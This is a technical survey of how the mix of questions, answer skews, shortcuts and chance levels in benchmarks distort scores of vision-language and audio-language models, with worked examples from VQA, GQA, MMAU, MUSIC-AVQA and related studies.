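# How the composition of test sets biases the evaluation of vision-language and audio-language models

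## What a benchmark score measures and how the mix of questions enters it

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An audio-language model does the same with speech, music or other sound. Researchers compare such models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and reporting the share that each model gets right. That share depends on the model and on the composition of the benchmark, meaning which kinds of question it contains and how many of each, how the right answers are distributed, and which inputs a model needs to find them. The composition can make the weaker of two models score higher. It can also give a model a high score for "seeing" or "hearing" when the model got most of its answers from the text.

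### How a test works

An item is a test question with its image, video or sound and a reference answer, which the designers count as correct. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so each item also lists answer options, typically four, of which one is the reference answer and the others are distractors. The evaluator gives the model the image, video or sound with the question and options, records the option it picks, and marks the item right or wrong. Accuracy is the fraction of items marked right.

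Most of these models contain an ordinary language model, called the text backbone. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), an overview of audio-language models, describes the usual three parts: an encoder that turns sound into numerical features, an adapter that fits those features to the language model, and the language model itself, which developers usually take ready-made from a text-only family such as LLaMA. Vision-language models often have the same structure. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, then a small network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one unit, and then a Qwen3 language model.

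Developers train the backbone on a large amount of text before attaching anything to it, and that text contains many facts about how things look and sound. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) tests this knowledge by asking questions about sounds to language models that cannot process audio. A model's language prior is what it can guess about an answer from the wording of the question and from general knowledge. If the prior is strong enough, the model can answer the item without the recording.

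Some newer models do not start from a finished text backbone. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that most vision-language models still use the attached-encoder design, but *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports that developers increasingly mix visual data into the base training. This change probably won't remove the language prior, because these models also learn from text, and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) found that at a given model size, mixing the inputs from the start preserves text performance better than adding vision later. However, evaluators may no longer have a separate backbone to test on its own.

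### The score as a weighted mean

Sort the items of a benchmark into types, so that each item belongs to exactly one. Let wₖ be the share of items of type k, and aₖ the model's accuracy on that type. The overall score is then

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ, with the shares adding up to 1.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any way of sorting the items. The model's answers determine the accuracies, while the benchmark's designers set the shares, often without meaning to, when they decide how many questions of each kind to collect.

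Suppose model A scores 90% on knowledge questions and 40% on perception questions, while model B scores 70% and 60%.

| Knowledge / perception | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 75% | 67% |
| 50 / 50 | 65% | 65% |
| 30 / 70 | 55% | 63% |

The two models are the same in every row. If w is the share of knowledge questions, A's overall lead in points is 20w − 20(1 − w), or 40w − 20. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that share therefore adds four points to A's lead, and the ranking reverses at 50/50 because the two models' advantages are equal. If B led by 40 points on perception, A would need two-thirds knowledge questions to tie. If A led on both types, no mix could put B ahead, so the composition of a benchmark matters most when it compares models with different strengths.

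The mix of questions can change which of two real systems scores higher. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) sorted 1.65 million questions about images into 12 types and tested a range of systems on them. A plain four-layer neural network beat MCB, a more elaborate system, by 81.07% to 79.20%. When each type had equal weight, MCB led by 65.75% to 60.87%. Much of the reversal comes from the "absurd" questions, which ask about things that are not in the picture and always have the answer "does not apply". They make up 22% of the dataset, and the plain network scored 95.96% on them against 83.44% for MCB. If they make up the same share of the test portion, they gave the plain network an advantage of about 2.8 points over MCB, which is more than its overall lead of 1.87 points.

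*REEL* (Liang and He, 2026) compared having a model answer questions about a long video from sampled frames with having it answer from a written record it had made of those frames beforehand. For Gemma-3-12B on HD-EPIC, a benchmark of first-person video, the written record scored 4.6 points higher under the benchmark's own mix of questions but 0.1 points lower when every question type counted equally. The apparent benefit of the written record therefore came from which question types were common in the benchmark.

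*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs of text-only language models reverse order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The figure may not hold for vision-language or audio-language models, but it suggests that such reversals are common enough to be a concern.

Equal weights are not neutral either. In Kafle and Kanan's dataset, a type with 521 questions counts as much as one with 657,134 under equal weighting, and splitting a type in two doubles its weight relative to the other types. The best weights match the model's intended use. If no particular use is intended, the accuracies by type are more informative than any average of them.

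### Three faults of composition

People usually use benchmark scores to draw conclusions about a model's ability, not just its accuracy on a particular list of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports such a conclusion. A test set's composition can weaken that support in three ways.

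A benchmark is unbalanced when some question types take up a larger share of it than the ability it is supposed to measure would warrant. In Kafle and Kanan's dataset, a test of general image understanding, questions like "Is there a cat in the image?" make up 40% of the items, while questions like "What object can be used to break glass?" make up 0.03%. The cat question is a good item on its own, and nobody can find the imbalance by inspecting items one at a time.

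**Answers reachable without the intended input.** A shortcut is a way to reach the reference answer without using the ability the item is meant to test. One item in the audio benchmark MMAU asks the model to listen to a recording and identify the source of the "moo" sound. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "moo" reveals the answer. A model can therefore pick "cow" without hearing the recording.

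Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two sources of shortcuts in visual benchmarks. Some shortcuts come from general knowledge. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual dimensions of refrigerators. Others come from regularities in the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", so a model that has learned this pattern can do well without counting. A careful reader can spot the refrigerator problem in a single question but has to look at many questions to find the counting problem.

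**Uneven coverage of modalities.** A modality is a kind of input, such as text, image, video or sound. Coverage is uneven when few or no items need one of the modalities the benchmark is supposed to test, or when the items need the modalities in only one order. *OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the inventory of the company whose goodwill is 8314?" The model has to use the goodwill figure to find the company in an image, then look up its inventory in a text. The item is sensible, but a benchmark made entirely of such items would not show how well a model handles speech or goes from text to image.

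A test item covers only the inputs needed to answer it, which may be fewer than the inputs it comes with. A question about a video with a soundtrack does not test hearing if the pictures are enough to answer it. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) therefore labels items by their dependence on each input, with categories such as "visual-dominant" and "synergistic". Shortcuts can also make coverage uneven, because a nominally audio-visual benchmark will barely test hearing if enough of its items can be answered without the sound.

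### Chance level and chance correction

A model that guesses at random still gets some items right. With N answer options its expected accuracy, the chance level, is 1/N: 25% for four options and 50% for yes/no questions. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, gives the plain reason to care. A score of 0.5 shows nothing where chance is 1/2, and shows something where chance is 1/4. The usual remedy is the chance-corrected score,

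(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect result and negative for anything worse than guessing. An accuracy of 60% becomes 47% with four options and only 20% with two.

When the number of options varies, evaluators can correct for chance item by item, as *MuseBench* (2026) does for questions about audiovisual art. A right answer then scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 2 for a yes/no item and 4/3 for a four-option item, so each yes/no item now affects the average one and a half times as much. In a benchmark with mixed formats, this reweighting can change the ranking of the models.

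Chance matters even more when evaluators withhold an input. In a text-only run, which papers also call a blind run, the model gets the question and the options but no image, video or sound, and its accuracy is called the text-only score. Dividing this score by the full accuracy doesn't give the share of the full accuracy that comes from text, because guessing contributes to both numbers. In the experiments by Foo and colleagues, the audio-language model DeSTA-2.5 scored 65.2% on MMAU with the sound and 28.1% without it, a ratio of 43%. Chance was 25%, so the model barely did better than guessing without the sound. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the ratio to 8%. The raw ratio is most misleading for weak models. A model that scores 30% with the sound and 25% without it has a ratio of 83%, although its text-only score is no better than chance.

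Subtracting a model's text-only score from its full accuracy avoids this problem because the chance level cancels out. The difference, called the input gain, is 37.1 points for DeSTA-2.5. One weakness of input gain is that a model with a high text-only score has less room to improve.

Chance correction does not account for shortcuts. The value 1/N assumes uniform random guessing, and a model that knows which answers are common can beat it. On Kafle and Kanan's questions, a baseline that ignored the image and always gave the most frequent answer for the question's type scored 51.15%. A text-only run detects more of these shortcuts, but its overall score is also a weighted mean and can hide a group of questions that are easy to answer without the image. In test sets built from the image collections ADE and COCO, *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) found that a text-only model scored only marginally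 above chance overall but reached substantial accuracy on questions about relative location.

### Biased models, leaked answers and wrong labels

All three faults of composition are in the test set. A model can also be biased, usually because of its training data, and faults in the test set and bias in the model need separate evidence. Brown and colleagues distinguish "training failures", where biased training data keeps a model from generalising, from "evaluation failures", where the test set contains patterns that a model could exploit. A test set can contain such patterns even if no current model exploits them. The "moo" item, for example, is flawed whether or not a given model used the audio to answer it.

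Kafle and Kanan tested the winning system of a 2016 visual question answering contest, which had been trained on two older datasets, by asking it whether various objects were present in images. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. The system got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right and 11.2% of the "no" questions, an average of 49%, which is about chance. After training on the balanced questions it reached 95.02% and 92.26%, so its design was capable of the task. In one of the older datasets, 79% of questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes". On a test with that proportion, the original accuracies would give a score of about 71%, and the system would look fairly competent because the test had the same skew toward "yes" as the system.

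Test items leak when they and their answers end up in the model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. Even a well-composed item can leak. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of multimodal evaluation, treats leakage separately from shortcuts. Auditors look for leaks by searching training data for overlapping passages, for instance, and for shortcuts by rebalancing the answers. Both problems can let a model answer correctly with the image or sound withheld, so a text-only run does not show which one is responsible. New items written in the same way would remove the benefit of the leak but leave the shortcuts in place.

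Finally, the reference answer may be wrong. If a recording is of a cow but the designers labelled it "sheep", a model that answers "cow" loses the point. If 5% of the labels are wrong in this way, a perfect model scores 95%. Correcting the labels raises that score without changing what the questions require or how many there are of each type.

Researchers use several methods to find or correct faults in a test set's composition, and these methods do not all support the same kind of conclusion. Mathematical work defines when a question needs two inputs together. Counts of question types, answers and duplicates describe a test set's contents but cannot show that any model benefits from them. Experiments that withhold the image or sound show what a particular model can do without it, and training a text-only model on part of a test set reveals patterns that other models could learn. Researchers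 also change the answer options or format to see whether scores drop. Matched items, which differ in one controlled respect and have different answers, test more directly whether a model uses that difference. Finally, researchers filter out items that some check has flagged, which needs care because removing items also changes the weights.

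## Theory: when a question needs both the text and the image or sound

Whether an item needs the image, the text or both depends on how the answers are distributed over the possible combinations of inputs, so much of this question can be answered mathematically. Whether it is a fault for an item not to need the image is not a mathematical question, because it depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

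### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, apply partial information decomposition to datasets with two kinds of input. The method splits the information that a text and an image (or a sound) give about the answer into four parts. It builds on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the answer.

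Some information is unique to the text, as when a question asks how many legs a spider has and the legs aren't visible in the photograph. Some is unique to the image, as when every question in a set is "What animal is this?" and only the picture shows which answer is correct. Redundant information is present in both inputs, as when a question mentions "the barking" and the recording contains it. Synergistic information exists only in the combination. A listener who hears "great job" in a flat voice can recognise sarcasm from the mismatch between words and tone, but the transcript alone reads as praise and the tone alone could mean boredom.

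Write R for redundant information, U with a subscript for unique information and S for synergy. Then

I(text; answer) = R + U_text

I(image; answer) = R + U_image

I(text and image; answer) = R + U_text + U_image + S.

These are three equations for four unknowns, so solving them requires one more definition, which Liang and colleagues take from earlier work in information theory. They consider every possible dataset in which the text alone and the image alone each have the same relationship to the answer as in the real dataset, but texts and images may be paired differently. Among these, they find the dataset whose text and image together carry the least information about the answer. Synergy is how much more information about the answer the text and image together carry in the real dataset than in that one.

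A test with two photographs and two questions shows pure synergy:

| | "Is there a cat?" | "Is there a dog?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | yes | no |
| Photograph of a dog | no | yes |

If all four items are equally common, the answer is "yes" half the time for each question and half the time for each photograph. Someone who sees only one input can do no better than 50%, but with both they can get every answer right. Together, the inputs provide one bit of information about the answer, all of it synergy. This pattern is called XOR, and Liang and colleagues' estimators recover this value exactly.

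Suppose the designers collect k copies of the top-left item for each copy of the others. A text-only guesser who knows these proportions says "yes" to the cat question and is right k times out of k + 1. The guesser is still right half the time on the dog question. The text-only score is therefore (k + 1)/(k + 3), which is 60% for k = 2 and 67% for k = 3. An image-only guesser gets the same score, as does someone who ignores both inputs and always says "yes".

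A different skew produces a real language prior. Suppose the cat photograph is twice as common as the dog photograph, and both questions are asked about every photograph. "Yes" and "no" remain equally frequent, so always saying "yes" scores 50%, but answering "yes" to the cat question and "no" to the dog question scores 67%. The change looks small in bits, with 0.08 now unique to the text and 0.92 still synergistic. When only the top-left item is doubled, always saying "yes" scores 60%, but the question carries just 0.02 bits about the answer, because mutual information doesn't count the advantage of knowing that "yes" is common. A test set can therefore be more than 90% synergistic and still have a text-only score 10 or 17 points above chance, so a high synergy estimate does not replace a text-only run.

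Those scores are upper limits, which a real model reaches only if it has learned the proportions, for example from training data with the same skew. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may not stop a model from relying on those proportions. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model overall, and that the difference is exactly the information the image adds once the question is known, which is U_image + S in the decomposition. If the training questions mostly determine their answers, this difference is small, and using the image barely lowers the loss. The proof compares two ideal models, so it doesn't show that any actual model ignores its images.

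### What the estimates describe

Nobody knows the true values for real datasets, so Liang and colleagues estimated them. They put synergy at 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and 83% in CLEVR, which asks about computer-drawn shapes. To check these estimates, they had three people rate 50 items from each dataset, and the raters attributed all the information in both to synergy.

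The ranking of the four parts is more trustworthy than the percentages. On artificial data containing 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the two estimators returned only 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, plus some redundancy that wasn't there. The values also depend on how the researcher represents the inputs. Liang and colleagues described the same points once by horizontal and vertical position and once by angle and distance. The total was the same, but it was divided very differently among the four parts.

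*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies the decomposition to models' predictions instead of the reference answers, covering 26 models on four benchmarks. Synergy was high on MMBench (general visual reasoning) and POPE (whether an object is present). It was clearly lower on Reefknot, which also tests for invented visual content, and on the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where information unique to the text played a larger part. Xiu and colleagues treat these results as profiles of how models behave, not as labels for the datasets. That seems right, because the calculation uses no reference answers, so a model that combines question and image wrongly also shows synergy.

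Models can rely mostly on one modality even when a question is meant to require both. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hold the question fixed and decompose the information that video and sound add to it. They tested three models on questions about music videos that the dataset's designers meant to require both. The models' decisions still depended mostly on information unique to either the video or the sound, and they relied more on the video.

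The decomposition doesn't strictly apply to a single item, because one item with one answer has no distribution to decompose. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* labels individual items, so it presents the decomposition as a conceptual tool.

### Replacing a model by a sum

Hessel and Lee (2020) offer a more direct test of a model in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* They call a model additive if its score for each possible answer is the sum of a text-only score and an image-only score, f(text) + g(image). In such a model, the image changes the score for "yes" by the same amount whatever the question is.

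Their test, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a trained model with the additive function closest to it. The evaluator runs the model on all N² pairings of the N items' texts and images, most of them mismatched, then averages each text's scores over all images and each image's scores over all texts. An item's additive score is its text's average plus its image's average, minus the average over all pairs. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller total squared difference from the model's scores on these pairs. If accuracy falls when the additive scores replace the original ones, the model was getting some answers right by relating the text to the image.

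If a perfect model on the balanced cat-and-dog test outputs +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", every average is zero. The additive version therefore outputs zero for every question, which favors neither answer, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Accuracy also dropped sharply on real datasets balanced in a similar way. Making LXMERT, a vision-language model, additive lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the text and image still helped a good deal when used separately.

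Hessel and Lee also tested seven unbalanced tasks built from social media posts. In six of them, the replacement barely lowered performance. On one task, judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures, a model capable of relating text to image scored 80.9%, its additive version scored 80.7%, and a separate, simpler additive model scored 76.1%. Nearly all of the first model's advantage over the simpler one therefore came from handling the separate inputs better. Without the score for the additive version, most researchers would have concluded that the interaction between text and image mattered.

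EMAP finds the additive function closest to the model's scores, which is not necessarily the most accurate additive function. On the balanced cat-and-dog test, suppose a rule gives one point if the question is about a cat and one point if the photograph shows a cat, and answers "yes" only at two points. This rule is additive and gets three of the four items right, so an additive model can score 75% on a test where the text-only and image-only scores are both exactly at chance. A score of 75% on a balanced yes/no benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model checks the question against the picture. Hessel and Lee recommend reporting the strongest additive model one can train as well as the EMAP result, and this example shows why both are necessary.

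The method also assumes a fixed list of answers that mean the same thing for every item. In most current multiple-choice benchmarks, the options change between items, so B may be "a violin" in one and "1987" in the next. Averaging an image's effect on "B" over all questions is then almost meaningless, and the additive version would be close to a text-only model. The amount of computation is a smaller problem, because although 500 items take 250,000 runs, evaluators can work with samples.

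Finally, an EMAP result describes a particular model on particular data. If the replacement does not lower the model's score, the test items may not require any interaction between the inputs. Hessel and Lee also consider two explanations that do not concern the test set. The model may have had too few training examples to learn the interaction, or it may process each input too poorly for the interaction to help.

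### Why skews appear when people write questions

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical reason to expect skewed datasets. They start from the strong assumption that, in a test of language understanding, no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the answer. They call tasks that meet this assumption competency problems. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't judge by the word alone because it can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences.

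They then model a biased annotator. The annotator draws candidate items from a perfectly balanced supply, but whenever an item contains a certain word and has the less expected of two answers, discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the items with that word, the expected answer then has a share of

1 / (2 − r).

The share is 50% when r = 0, 52.6% when r = 0.1 and 67% when r = 0.5. Collecting more items from the same annotators does not change the share and reduces only the random noise around it. A standard one-sided test flags a word when the observed share exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where n is the number of times the word occurs and z is set by the required confidence. This threshold falls towards 50% as the dataset grows, so any bias eventually becomes detectable. At the usual 5% level, a bias of r = 0.1 typically becomes detectable after about 980 occurrences, and a bias of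 r = 0.01 after about 107,000.

Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from or contradict the other. They found many more words that appear disproportionately with one answer than earlier studies had, and models had learned these associations. When shown a single word with no context, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated answer 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the most skewed words than for the least skewed ones. On a much smaller dataset, the difference for a comparable model was 2 points.

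The argument shows only that biases become detectable, and they may still be small. Guessing from a word with a 52.6% share gains 2.6 points over chance on the items that contain it, however many items there are. The opposite problem, a useful shortcut that goes undetected, matters more for vision-language and audio-language benchmarks, which often have only one or two thousand items. If a word occurs in 100 of them, the 5% test does not detect its bias unless its share exceeds about 58%.

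Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome looks as if annotators had discarded items, not that they actually work this way. They also note that the biases of different annotators partly cancel out, except for those that all of them share. The assumption is harder to apply to questions about images. The word "colour" in a question rules out "seven" as an answer, but that isn't a shortcut. The assumption is therefore reasonable here only if it is limited to the plausible answers, such as the four options of a multiple-choice item.

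Even in text, some correlations are more suspect than others. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the answer, such as "please" in a question, from features that matter but don't determine the answer on their own, such as "not", which can reverse it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) argues that a correlation is most worrying when changing the feature wouldn't change the correct answer, because such correlations often disappear in other data. "Cat" in "Is there a cat?" does matter to the answer. The problem in the skewed test is how often cat questions accompany cat photographs, and designers can only fix that by changing the pairing.

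### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that designers can't balance away every correlation and shouldn't want to. To show why they can't, they give an example with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is balanced, appearing equally often in positive and negative phrases. Yet a model can memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and will then misjudge "not very good". To prevent this, a designer would have to balance pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text no longer helps predict the answer, and a model has nothing left to learn. They leave open whether there is a useful stopping point between too little balancing and too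 much.

With two modalities, balancing naturally stops at the individual inputs. In the cat-and-dog test, the designer balances the answers for each complete question and for each photograph, but not for each pair of the two, because that would mean showing the same photograph with the same question and two different answers. Balancing each input requires every question to appear with images that give it different answers, which is the idea behind matched items. Many natural questions don't allow that. For example, the number of legs on a normal spider is the same whatever the photograph. Balancing each input also doesn't rule out the additive rule that scored 75%.

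Schwartz and Stanovsky's second claim is that balancing removes useful knowledge. If someone asks who the president is without giving a year, a sensible speaker names the current one. A model trained only on data in which every such default is balanced out would never learn to do this. They accept that some balancing improves models, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where they want models to have no default.

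This part of the argument is about training sets. Leaving an item out of a test doesn't remove any knowledge from the model. Defaults are also most useful when the context is incomplete, and an image often supplies what is missing. If the photograph shows a pink toilet, the fact that most toilets are white is no longer a reason to answer "white". So the objection is a reason not to balance everything a model learns from, but a much weaker reason not to balance a test of whether the model uses the image. It does apply to tests of knowledge, where removing every item with a predictable answer would defeat the test's purpose.

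### When prior knowledge is a flaw

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gardner and colleagues say that a system for sorting film reviews should make use of "amazing", and that the word is a distraction only if the goal is to test understanding. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) likewise define a spurious correlation as a dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. So someone has to decide what shouldn't matter before any calculation can find a shortcut.

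That decision is part of establishing a benchmark's construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* shows how often designers leave it vague. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 articles from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 522, from which 29 experts selected and coded 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested or covered a concept with no clear definition. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers coded 46 articles twice and agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review excluded benchmarks that require audio or video, so its figures may not hold for them.

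One of its recommendations is to measure only the intended ability. If a benchmark requires world knowledge but isn't meant to test it, designers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores, so that a model doesn't lose points for lacking it. The opposite error is at least as important in vision-language benchmarks, where a model can use its knowledge to earn points on questions meant to test vision. Running the model on the text alone can reveal points earned this way.

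Another check compares benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria that psychologists introduced in the 1950s. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a visual benchmark correlated more strongly with their scores on written exams than with their scores on other visual benchmarks, that would suggest the benchmark doesn't mainly measure visual ability. It wouldn't prove it, because developers with more resources tend to improve all of a model's abilities at once.

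Whether a text-answerable item is flawed depends on what the test is claimed to measure, although some items are flawed under any claim. *DatBench* (2026) sorts items that models answer without the image into three groups: those answered from world knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through; those answered by guessing what is likely, such as that a toilet is white; and those solved by logic or arithmetic alone. A correct answer about the mosquito is fair evidence of biological knowledge but no evidence that the model can read a diagram. The arithmetic item would be acceptable in a test of arithmetic. But exploiting the frequent answer "2" in VSI-Bench's counting questions demonstrates neither visual ability nor world knowledge. Neither does using answers that the wording gives away, which *MMGist* (2026) separates from world knowledge.

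MMMU is a benchmark of university-level questions with images. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet a text-only model trained on part of the benchmark learned little that helped with the rest. This suggests that much of the score comes from prior knowledge rather than a regularity in the test set. The questions may therefore be a good test of expert knowledge, but much of the score doesn't show that a model understands expert images.

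Benchmarks may still contain questions that models can answer without the image, even after designers have tried to filter them out. MMStar's designers removed items that text-only models could solve. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 303 of its 1,500 items (20.2%), the tested models as a group were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. That count alone is weak evidence, because it would also include any item that every model fails both with and without the image. The audit treats only 3.2 of the 20.2 percentage points as real evidence of the problem, concentrated in the two categories where knowledge could plausibly replace the image.

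A medical example shows why the claim has to be specific. Suppose a question describes a traveller back from the tropics with recurring fever, shows a blood smear and asks for the diagnosis. A good doctor would suspect malaria before looking at the smear, and a model that answers "malaria" from the text has shown some medical knowledge, but not an ability to find the parasite. The item also doesn't test what the model would do with another patient's smear. Ahmed and colleagues tested unmodified vision-language models with blank and wrong images, in medicine and other fields, and found that the models gave answers unsupported by the image in 45% to 88% of cases. To test whether a model can read smears, a hospital needs items that pair the same history with different smears and different diagnoses.

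## Counting what test sets contain: question types, answers, duplicates and modalities

Counting the items in a test set reveals many faults in its composition before anyone runs a model. An auditor who has the questions and reference answers can find out how often each answer is correct, how many items there are of each type, what kinds of recording come with them, and how many items are near-copies of each other.

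### How often each answer is correct

The first large set of questions about photographs already had skewed answers. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, had online workers write three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and told them to ask only questions that require the image to answer. Yes/no questions made up 38.37% of the total, and 58.83% of their answers were "yes". Of the numeric answers, 26.04% were "2". White was the most common colour answer, ahead of red and blue. Kafle and Kanan attribute part of the excess of "yes" to people rarely asking whether a photograph contains something, such as an elephant, unless it does.

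Always answering "yes" scored 70.81% on the yes/no questions, although only 58.83% of the answers people gave to them were "yes". Ten people had answered each question, and an answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it. When people disagreed, "yes" and "no" could both earn full marks, so the scoring rule probably made the skew towards "yes" more useful to a guesser.

Questions generated from templates avoid the habits of question writers but still reflect regularities in the scenes. VSI-Bench generates its counting questions from templates, and the answer to more than half of them is "2". CV-Bench, another benchmark of visual skills, also uses templates for its depth questions, which ask which of two objects is nearer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase in none of 42. Someone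 who always picked the books and never the bookcase would get 94% and 100% of these questions right without seeing a picture, compared with 50% by guessing. Bookcases are probably farther away because they stand against walls, and a test of depth perception shouldn't reward knowing that.

Some skews don't appear in an overall count of answers. Dishwashers barely vary in size, for example, so a model can estimate the size of a dishwasher in VSI-Bench from the word alone. An auditor has to look at the answers for each object separately to find such skews.

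These counts don't show that a model uses the skews, because even a model that always counts correctly will answer "2" more than half the time. Brown and colleagues therefore trained a text-only model on part of each benchmark to see whether it could learn the skews.

MUSIC-AVQA has 45,867 questions about videos of musical performances, built from 33 templates. In *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, Liu, Dong and Zhang (2023) counted the answers for each template. They called a template biased if one answer accounted for more than 60% of its questions when there were two possible answers, or more than 50% when there were more than two. Fifteen templates, spread across seven of the nine question types, were biased. They then added about 8,100 questions, mostly with the rarer answers, to make a second version of the dataset.

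| Template | Common answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a voiceover? | no | 79.6% | 48.3% |
| Where is the performance? | indoor | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Is there a [instrument] sound? | yes | 76.0% | 52.5% |
| Are there [instrument] and [instrument] sounds? | yes | 78.8% | 61.5% |
| Which [instrument] makes the sound first/last? | simultaneously | 74% | 41% |
| Number of different instruments heard | 1 or 2 | 89% | 61% |
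| Number of different instruments seen | 1 or 2 | 91% | 80% |

The second version is much better balanced, but "yes" still exceeds the researchers' 60% limit in the fourth row, and 80% of the answers in the last row are "1" or "2". Part of the original skew came from wrong labels. Annotators had disagreed about what counts as a voiceover, and the researchers corrected 169 of the 1,278 labels they rechecked. These corrections alone lowered the share of "no" from 79.6% to 68%.

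Adding items to balance the answers can also create a new pattern. For the question "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?", 90% of the answers were "yes". To get more "no" answers, Liu and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of 794 videos with music from a different instrument, which half the time belonged to the same family. The new music doesn't match the player's movements, so a model may be able to answer "no" from the timing without recognising either instrument.

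### Evening out the answers

Designers can also balance answers by removing items, if they have enough to spare. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used a program to generate 22.7 million questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their properties and relations. Each question came with a formal description of its meaning, so the researchers could group questions broadly (all questions about colour) and narrowly (the colour of apples). Within each group, they discarded questions at random, more often when the answer was common, to make the answer frequencies more even. They also limited the ratio between the frequencies of each answer and the next most common one, which kept the answers in the same order of frequency.

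As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 questions ask the color of an apple, and the answer is "red" for 600, "green" for 300 and "yellow" for 100. If no answer may be more than 1.5 times as common as the next most common one, the designers would keep all 100 "yellow" questions, 150 "green" ones and 225 "red" ones. Always answering "red" would then score 47% instead of 60%, but the test would lose more than half of its questions. Hudson and Manning deliberately left some skew to preserve real-world tendencies.

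Smoothing raised the entropy of GQA's answers by 72%. Entropy is zero when only one answer occurs and highest when all answers are equally common. The researchers also limited the number of questions of each type and removed near-identical ones, which left 1.7 million questions. These were still partly guessable, since always giving the most common answer for each question's narrow group scored 31.31% overall and 58.80% on questions that ask whether something is true of the picture. A text-only network trained on GQA reached 41.07%, so it had learned more than the most common answer for each group. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which rebalanced the original VQA questions by pairing images, reports a 56% rise in entropy and also describes the result as not perfectly balanced.

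The choice of groups matters as much as the amount of smoothing, because an even overall split between "yes" and "no" can hide answers that are predictable from the question. *AGQA* (2021), a set of questions about videos, balances "yes" and "no" within narrow categories of content. For questions with more possible answers, it limits 20% of the answers to at most 30% of the questions. *ReasonVQA* (2025) keeps only the ten most frequent answers in each group, then removes some of the questions with the most common ones. This makes guessing harder, but the test covers less because every question with a rarer answer is removed.

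Kafle and Kanan object that balancing every type of question would be difficult and distort real-world statistics. They leave the questions unchanged and instead calculate accuracy separately for each reference answer, then average the results. On questions about the specific kind of object, such as "What kind of furniture is in the picture?", the 2016 contest winner scored 85.54% under the usual scoring but only 23.22% when every answer had equal weight. The 25 most common of the 385 answers covered over 80% of these questions.

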